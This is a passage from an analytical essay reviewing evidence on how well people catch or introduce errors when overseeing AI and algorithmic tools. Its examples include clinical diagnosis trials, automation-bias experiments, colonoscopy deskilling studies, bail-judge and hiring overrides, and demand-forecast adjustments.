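The 44.4% for McDuff and colleagues is the score for clinicians who had search tools. Unaided, they scored 33.6%. Search is the fairer comparison because doctors can already look things up. After using AMIE, clinicians added the right diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. After using search alone, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. AMIE therefore led to about twice as many corrections as search, without causing clinicians to drop more right diagnoses.

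Summaries of the research show how little evidence there is on teams. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight comparisons of doctors and AI, only three of which measured doctors using the AI. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could combine only two to estimate the effect on accuracy. They estimated that doctors with a language model are right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval (0.08 to 32.74) is far too wide to be useful.

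#### Right suggestions that doctors did not use

The kidney trial best shows why the team fell short, because it recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw the AI's suggestion. In 178 responses, the doctor initially missed the diagnosis and GPT-5 got it right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 initial answers that were right, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

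Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the AI rarely caused errors, which is true when the doctors' own answers are the starting point. The results are much worse when the AI's output is the starting point, because the 93 correct suggestions that the doctors didn't use then count as introduced errors. Those 93 are more than a third of all the correct suggestions GPT-5 gave these doctors. With an AI that is wrong 23% of the time, even a person who caught every error would do worse than the AI alone if they spoiled more than 30% of its correct answers.

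Before seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors in the AI group answered correctly 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors in the group without AI. Perhaps they made less effort because they knew help was coming. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestion therefore exaggerates the benefit, and the comparison between groups in the table is more reliable.

### Objections to the medical trials

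These trials relied on written cases, which probably favour the AI. Clinicians had already chosen the relevant findings and left out much of the confusion of a real consultation. The doctor and the AI then usually read the same text, so the doctor had almost no extra information. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a team has the least to gain when its members share this much information. A broken-leg case, in which the doctor knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks, can hardly occur if everything known about the patient is on the page. Goh and colleagues warn that their diagnosis trial does not justify letting a language model diagnose patients without a physician's oversight.

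Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But in the trial by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE did better than the clinicians even though they had images and tables that it did not.

A second objection is that the "AI alone" had expert help. In both trials by Goh and colleagues, the researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and pasted in the whole case with the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, with little or no training. The AI-alone score therefore measures what GPT-4 can do when someone sets it up well. A hospital could do this by building a good prompt into its software.

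Prompting cannot explain the whole gap. In the kidney trial, every doctor in the AI group saw GPT-5's prepared suggestion without writing a prompt, yet these doctors still scored about 20 points below the AI alone. Training may help in other ways. Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors in a lower-middle-income country who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for doctors without a language model. That comparison does not separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model.

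The diagnosis trial also used only six cases and three runs of GPT-4, so the model's advantage over physicians using conventional resources could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Six different cases could have produced a very different gap. McDuff and colleagues avoided this problem by using 302 cases, although these were difficult published cases, which are not typical of a doctor's work.

The management trial gave points for good answers but took none away for bad ones. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have scored higher for that reason. The scoring also could not detect introduced errors such as a doctor adding a harmful treatment to an otherwise good plan.

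### Comparing doctors with the model they used

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the same cases to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and compared its scores with those from the two trials by Goh and colleagues.

| Median score | Management | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% | 74% |
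| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |

In the management column, the physicians who scored 41% used GPT-4, which scored 42% alone, so they did about as well as the model did without them. None of them used o1-preview, which scored 89%, so the column doesn't show that physicians made its results worse, and nobody knows how they would have scored with it. The figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because these are medians and the earlier ones are means.

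The size of o1-preview's lead is also uncertain. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between the model and physicians without AI cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better. A scoring system that rewards complete answers and ignores wrong ones would favour a model that lists many possibilities. The two physicians who scored o1-preview's management answers were also not among the three who graded the original trial, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

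Brodeur and colleagues also tested a related model, o1, on the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, which partly addresses the objection about tidied-up cases. Two physicians and the model each suggested diagnoses, and two other physicians rated them without knowing which were the AI's. Using only the information available on arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. At admission to a ward or intensive care, o1 scored 82% and the better physician 79%.

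The AI's advantage thus shrank as more information came in, at least over the better physician. The test also did not include human-AI teams. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the test measured second opinions rather than real-time decisions.

### Patients using a language model

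The largest gap between an AI and its users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,298 people in the UK. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they liked. The participants read about a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what they would do.

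The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* reports that when researchers tested the models without participants, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, and did no better than those who used other sources.

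The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre lists several difficulties that users had with the models. Users often did not know what information to give, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell which was which. Of these difficulties, only the last resembles what a person faces when checking an AI's output. A user who leaves out an important symptom makes the AI's answer worse before anyone can check it.

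Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were relaying somebody else's case. A person with a real headache knows how it feels, can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario does not cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. But the scenario had already picked out the symptoms that mattered, which a real patient would have to do alone. The objection is a good reason not to apply the exact figures to real patients, but it does not show that real patients would do much better.

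The 94.9% is also a poor baseline for this use of AI, because the models worked alone from descriptions written by researchers. At home, somebody has to describe the symptoms, so it is more useful to compare people using these models with people using other sources, or with people using software that asks better questions. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are well behind current models. A newer model might ask for the missing information, but the study does not show how much that would help.

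### Hurricanes and bail

Weather forecasts are a useful test outside medicine because they can soon be checked against what the storm did. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models before issuing an official forecast. In 2025, those models included a new AI model from Google DeepMind.

Over that season, DeepMind's model generally predicted where storms would go more accurately than the official forecasts did, so forecasters would have done better by copying its tracks.

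Over one season, the official storm track forecasts were less accurate than an AI model's, even though forecasters learn within days how far off they were. This suggests that quick feedback is not always enough for people to match a strong AI. But one season contains few storms, and forecasters have to decide which model to trust before they know which will do best.

The Dane County bail hearings described earlier, a legal example with real outcomes, do not show a similar advantage for the algorithm. One likely reason is that the judge could know a great deal that the bail formula left out, while hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model probably work from much the same observations.

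## Why people miss AI errors

A person who doesn't correct an AI's error may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, or may have abandoned a correct one after seeing the AI's.

For a yes-or-no question, this means that

catch rate ≈ (share of the AI's errors the person would get right alone) × (share of those right answers they keep)

In the knee MRI study, this is 73% × 91%, or 66%. Missing information and loss of skill lower the first percentage, automation bias and persuasive explanations lower the second, and poor attention can lower both. Each cause should show up differently in the data.

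| Cause | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | People do worse on cases with wrong AI output than on the same cases without it |
| Fading attention | The catch rate falls as errors become rarer, even if they are no harder to spot |
| Lack of time | The catch rate rises when people have longer for each case |
| Lack of information | More time does not help, but another source of evidence does |
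| Persuasive explanations | People agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong |
| Loss of skill | Accuracy without the AI falls over time |

### Automation bias

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments with planted errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. More than a third were final-year medical students, and the rest were physicians. The participants read beforehand that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in tests. In the experiment, it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

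The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI output in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks, but in the last block these physicians had a final catch rate of only 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first did not help, and these physicians must have given up right answers after seeing the AI's.

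In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra hint that something was wrong. They cannot tell how much this mismatch contributed to the result. But the first answers in that block came from the same mismatched recordings, so confusion about the recordings is unlikely to fully explain it.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. The early decline was hard to see. A physician who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 3 of the first ten cases and 4 or 5 of the next ten, but on 7 or 8 in the last block. The physicians may have taken such disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes, because their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the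 AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Experience offers some protection against missing AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

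| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong (catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

At these rates, if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists would give a wrong rating about 38% of the time and very experienced ones about 29%. Only the very experienced would do better than someone who copied every suggestion.

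The two columns come from different mammograms, so differences in how hard the images were could explain some of the gap. This problem arose in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images and the fictitious AI was wrong on three. The participants did worse on those three images than on the others even without the AI, but the gap widened when they saw its answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, so the average alone would not have shown the wider gap.

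#### Experiments that measured overall accuracy

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who suddenly had trouble breathing. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each to be a cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

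Clinicians were less accurate with the biased model than without it, which is good evidence that the model made their diagnoses worse. We can't tell from this comparison how often they caught the model's errors, because the score covers three diagnoses for each patient and a biased model can still be right about some of them.

Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All could consult GPT-4o's suggestions on six written cases. Physicians who received only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%.

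This gap of 11.6 points includes the benefit of good advice that the second group missed, as well as any harm from the bad advice. Nobody can separate the two without a group that had no AI. But the average also understates the effect on participants who consulted the AI, since only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the flawed suggestions had no effect on the rest, the gap among those who consulted it was about 17 points.

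### Lack of time or information

A reviewer who suspects an error still needs time to check and something to check against. The expert judges in the Cedars-Sinai study took about 20 minutes to score a visit, and few clinics could spend that long checking each AI suggestion. Time alone is not enough, though, because the physicians in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed 42% of the errors in the last block. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they cannot show how much a time limit lowers the catch rate.

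Experiments often remove information that people would have at work. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a test in which radiographers and students saw X-ray images one at a time, on their own devices, and could not return to an earlier image until the end of the examination. In practice, a radiographer would look at all the images before deciding. Participants were less accurate than the researchers expected, and some of the errors they missed may have resulted more from seeing the images separately than from trusting the AI.

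People may also fail to use evidence they do have. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

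| Result | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so following the labels at first was reasonable, but it limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left an average of only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how rarely such patients recovered without the drug.

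A lack of evidence cannot fully explain the mistake. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered at about the same rate. This was a fair test of the drug, but the physicians still rated it at 47.

Most people in Li and Steyvers' experiment did learn when to trust an AI, probably because their feedback was more direct. Vinas and colleagues showed participants only whether each patient recovered, leaving them to compare recovery rates across four groups in their heads. Feedback at work is often indirect too. For example, a patient can recover despite a wrong decision.

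The physicians might have been more sceptical if they had known the AI was unproven. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had tested it, and they think participants probably assumed somebody had. Doctors usually have good reason not to overrule an established classification based on only a few patients.

### From planted errors to practice

Only two of the experiments with detailed results give a catch rate.

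| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | Always | 58% right | Catch rate |
| Mammograms | 30% of the last 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% right when the AI was wrong | Catch rate |
| Breathing problems | Biased model in half of the AI-assisted cases | 11.3 points below unaided accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
| Six written cases | Some suggestions flawed | 73.3%, compared with 84.9% | Difference in reasoning scores |
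| Invented drug | Labels carried no information | Physicians trusted the labels | Treatment choices and beliefs |

None of these figures should be used directly in the break-even formula for a real system. Few hospitals would keep an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, let alone one that was always wrong. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so the catch rate may be lower with an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

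Researchers also choose which outputs to make wrong. If they plant errors in easy cases, people will catch more of them than they would of a real AI's errors, which are often in cases that people find hard too. Other study conditions can make people catch fewer errors than they would in practice. For example, a physician listening to a recorded heart sound cannot examine the patient or check other vital signs, either of which might reveal the error. Participants also know that a mistake will not hurt anyone.

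The finding that wrong AI output makes people less accurate is more likely to apply in other settings than the size of the effect. The heart-sound and breathing studies both found this drop in accuracy when they compared people's answers with their own unaided performance. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when language models made mistakes that nobody had planted, although they did not assign people to groups at random.

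### When errors are rare

As errors become rarer, people can catch a smaller share of them even if they look just as carefully. Suppose a checker notices something odd about 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the questions have yes-or-no answers.

| AI error rate | Odd-looking wrong outputs per 1,000 cases | Odd-looking right outputs per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 |
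| 5% | 40 | 95 |
| 1% | 8 | 99 |

Overriding every output that looks odd corrects twice as many outputs as it spoils when the error rate is 20%, but spoils 12 times as many as it corrects when the rate is 1%. At the lower rate, a checker who wants to be right as often as possible should stop overriding outputs just because they look odd, which would reduce their catch rate from 80% to zero.

A checker may miss more AI errors because they demand stronger evidence before changing an output, or because they are paying less attention. Demanding stronger evidence lowers both the catch rate and the introduction rate. When attention fades, the checker stops noticing what is odd about wrong outputs, so the catch rate can fall without any drop in the introduction rate. Measuring both rates therefore helps distinguish the two explanations.

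There is some direct evidence that people look less carefully when an AI is helping. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when an AI was marking growths on the screen. It also cites one in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected help from an AI. In the kidney trial described earlier, doctors who knew that an AI suggestion was coming also gave worse first answers than doctors without AI.

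An AI that marks the right places saves people from searching, so less eye movement can be harmless. It becomes a problem when the AI misses something and nobody is looking elsewhere. These experiments compare working with an AI to working without one, so they don't isolate the effect of errors being rare. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the same errors at different frequencies, for example once in 5 cases and once in 100.

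### Persuasive explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer if it makes a wrong answer look wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one example, in which a biased model diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs and signs of the patient's age, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

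The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without these explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the effect of the explanations runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations did not reliably help people spot the errors, but there is no sign that they made people more likely to accept them.

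Explanations in fluent language may be riskier. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that language models increase automation bias because their answers sound more certain than they should, but found no study that had tested this directly. An experiment led by Orson Xu at Columbia University comes closer to a direct test. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

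Clinical training probably helps doctors catch errors because they can compare the AI's explanation with what they already know. A fluent explanation is most dangerous for reviewers who could not have answered the question alone, and they would catch few errors even without it.

### Loss of skill

If people lose skill because they rely on an AI, they will recognise fewer of its errors even when they try to judge independently. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI for finding growths during colonoscopies. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after it.

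The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell even though the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

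Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics did not record a reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took.

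In the second period, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that used the AI. This is also below the earlier 28.4%, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Loss of skill could explain this drop only if it outweighed the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would explain lower detection both with and without the AI.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

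| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase, before the AI was introduced, and the third, after it was removed. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors might have lost some skill through using the AI but gained more through practice, since the two phases were on average 17 months apart. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

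The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors may also have lost effort more than skill, if they had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully on days without it. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Doctors who missed only small growths would therefore look worse in the Polish study and much the same in the Norwegian one.

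Neither study can show whether using the AI caused a change in skill, because neither followed similar doctors who worked without AI over the same months. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then compare how well both groups perform without it. To measure the effect on the catch rate, it would also have to count how many growths each group finds among those the AI misses.

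## Why people replace right answers with wrong ones

When a right output ends up wrong, the person has usually started with a wrong answer and kept it. For a yes-or-no question, this means that

introduction rate ≈ (share of the AI's right answers the person would get wrong alone) × (share of those wrong answers they keep)

In the knee MRI study, this is 23% × 84%, or 19%. The measured rate was 20%, because the radiologists also abandoned a few right answers that matched the AI's. Inconsistent judgement and attention to irrelevant details raise the first percentage. Attachment to one's own answer, distrust of the AI and fear of blame can raise the second.

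### Attachment to one's own answer, and distrust

People who give their own answer too much weight will stick to it in most disagreements with the AI, even if the AI is usually right in them. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, it was right 56% of the time, but they switched to its answer only 13% of the time. Rarely switching is reasonable for someone whose first answer is usually right in such disagreements, so the records have to show both how often the AI was right and how often the person switched.

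Distrust can have the same effect. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after it repeated a mistake. Some preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Most of this research concerns predictions of the future, such as how well applicants will do on a business degree. Research on automation bias has more often used tasks such as diagnosis, where a right answer already exists. However, the radiologists relied on the AI too little even though they were diagnosing.

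If people override right answers because they distrust the AI, they should override it more often after learning that it made an error. More frequent overrides can also be justified, because the AI may have become less accurate. In that case the extra overrides should correct more errors, but if the AI is as accurate as before, overrides made out of distrust will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

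### Judges who overruled a risk score

The most detailed evidence on inconsistency and irrelevant details comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again before the case ended) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

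To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers used the court's rota, which in effect assigned defendants at random to judges on similar shifts. Some judges released nearly everyone. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the tool would have done alone. Then they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge would not look inaccurate just for being strict.

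At the same release rate, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the tool. The judges released 83% of defendants, so out of every 100 defendants, they released about two more who went on to commit misconduct than the tool would have. Because the release rate was the same, they must also have detained about two more who would have stayed out of trouble. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, though the second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Differences in priorities do not seem to explain the result, because 91% of the judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

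#### Inconsistency

The differences between judges persisted over time. Each judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so a defendant's outcome depended partly on which judge was on duty.

Individual judges were also inconsistent in their own decisions. The researchers trained a program to predict judges' decisions from the facts in the file, which copies a judge's habits without the fluctuations. Under the less skilled judges, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the tool. Under the program, it would have been only 1.0 point higher, so about 2.5 points came from judges departing from their usual practice. Some of those departures might have reflected facts missing from the file, but if so, those facts did not improve the results.

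Any organisation with enough records can compare a reviewer with a simple model of that reviewer's own past decisions. A reviewer who does worse than the model is adding noise. Showing reviewers the same case twice, some weeks apart, tests for this noise more directly.

#### Irrelevant details

Less skilled judges were less willing than other judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, although these factors did predict misconduct. A detail that misleads people in this way will appear in many of their overrides, but those overrides will be right no more often than the ones without it.

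Recent events can also mislead people. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate hardly changed. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. The difference between the two groups is borderline statistically significant. The drop across all judges is clearer, and it faded by the fourth shift. A cluster of overrides after a memorable case suggests this kind of overreaction if the cases themselves haven't changed.

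### Fear of blame

Judges may be blamed when someone they release commits another crime, but they rarely hear about it when they detain someone unnecessarily. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share responsibility for it with the algorithm.

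Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Whether fear of blame makes people override more or less will depend on which mistake others are likely to notice. Their overrides should therefore favour the answer that is easier to defend, and become more or less common as public attention changes.

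### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Companies can score hiring decisions by how long the new employees stay. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The 445 hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired.

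Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, where the median worker left after 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 6% to 7% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The firms did not randomly assign how much freedom each manager had, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

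A second comparison comes closer to checking individual overrides, because the same firm hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. When managers hired a red first, the greens they had passed over stayed 14% longer than the red, and the yellows stayed 12% longer. If the managers had seen something good that the test missed, the applicants they made exceptions for should have stayed longer than the people they passed over.

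The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants declining. That explanation is less likely because the main result held when they kept only groups with at least as many greens as vacancies. Managers might also have chosen faster workers even if they would leave sooner, but the researchers found no sign of that among the quarter of hires whose output they could measure. They could not tell from their data whether managers misjudged applicants or preferred certain people.

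### Small and large changes to forecasts

Changes to a number, unlike overrides of a yes-or-no decision, vary in size. Companies usually forecast demand for their products by having a computer produce a first forecast, which planners then adjust, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*). *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a shorter account of research in four British-based companies, covers more than 60,000 forecasts, of which planners had adjusted 75%.

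At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments produced most of the improvement, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. The researchers think planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, such as news of a coming promotion, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. They suspect that planners made many of the small changes to show they were doing their job, or in response to random movements in sales. A consultant told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, before they tire.

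The direction of the change also mattered. More than a third of upward adjustments at the three companies should have been downward. If planners had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. In a conference abstract, they also say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment, as we would expect if distrust were a cause.

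The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do far worse, with upward adjustments raising its average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were trying to keep enough stock that it would rarely run out, while the software was predicting the most likely sales. Before counting an override as an introduced error, an organisation should check that the person and the system were estimating the same quantity.

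Later data are not much more encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. A statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts. A program can partly correct errors that lean in one direction, but not random ones.

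### Overrides that carried real information

Workers on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A software fault fed the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of real values, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been.

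The workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which only a supervisor could waive. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing an overestimate.

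These workers took the tool into account, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports after its introduction, up from 58%. They could recognise a bad score because they heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which will not be true of people hired later. Nobody knows what happened in the families the county did not investigate, so the study cannot give full rates of errors caught or introduced.

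The estimated 10% of bail judges who beat their tool also seem to have had useful information. The more skilled judges overrode the tool about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more skilled judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment. If treatment prevents misconduct, part of their success came from helping defendants rather than predicting better.

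A good override therefore depends on a fact that the system lacks and that predicts the outcome, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. How often a person overrides the system is a poor guide to whether the overrides are good. The size of a change is a better guide, but mainly because people demand better evidence before making a large one. If a company rewarded large changes, people would probably make them on weaker evidence, and size would no longer be a better guide.

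Feedback should help people tell useful facts from useless ones, although none of these field studies varied the feedback people received. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, Nigel Harvey advises planners to record whether their past adjustments were too large or too small. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Bail judges have a harder problem because they never learn which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. Perhaps for that reason, more experienced judges were not measurably better at overriding the tool.

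### From simple tools to current AI

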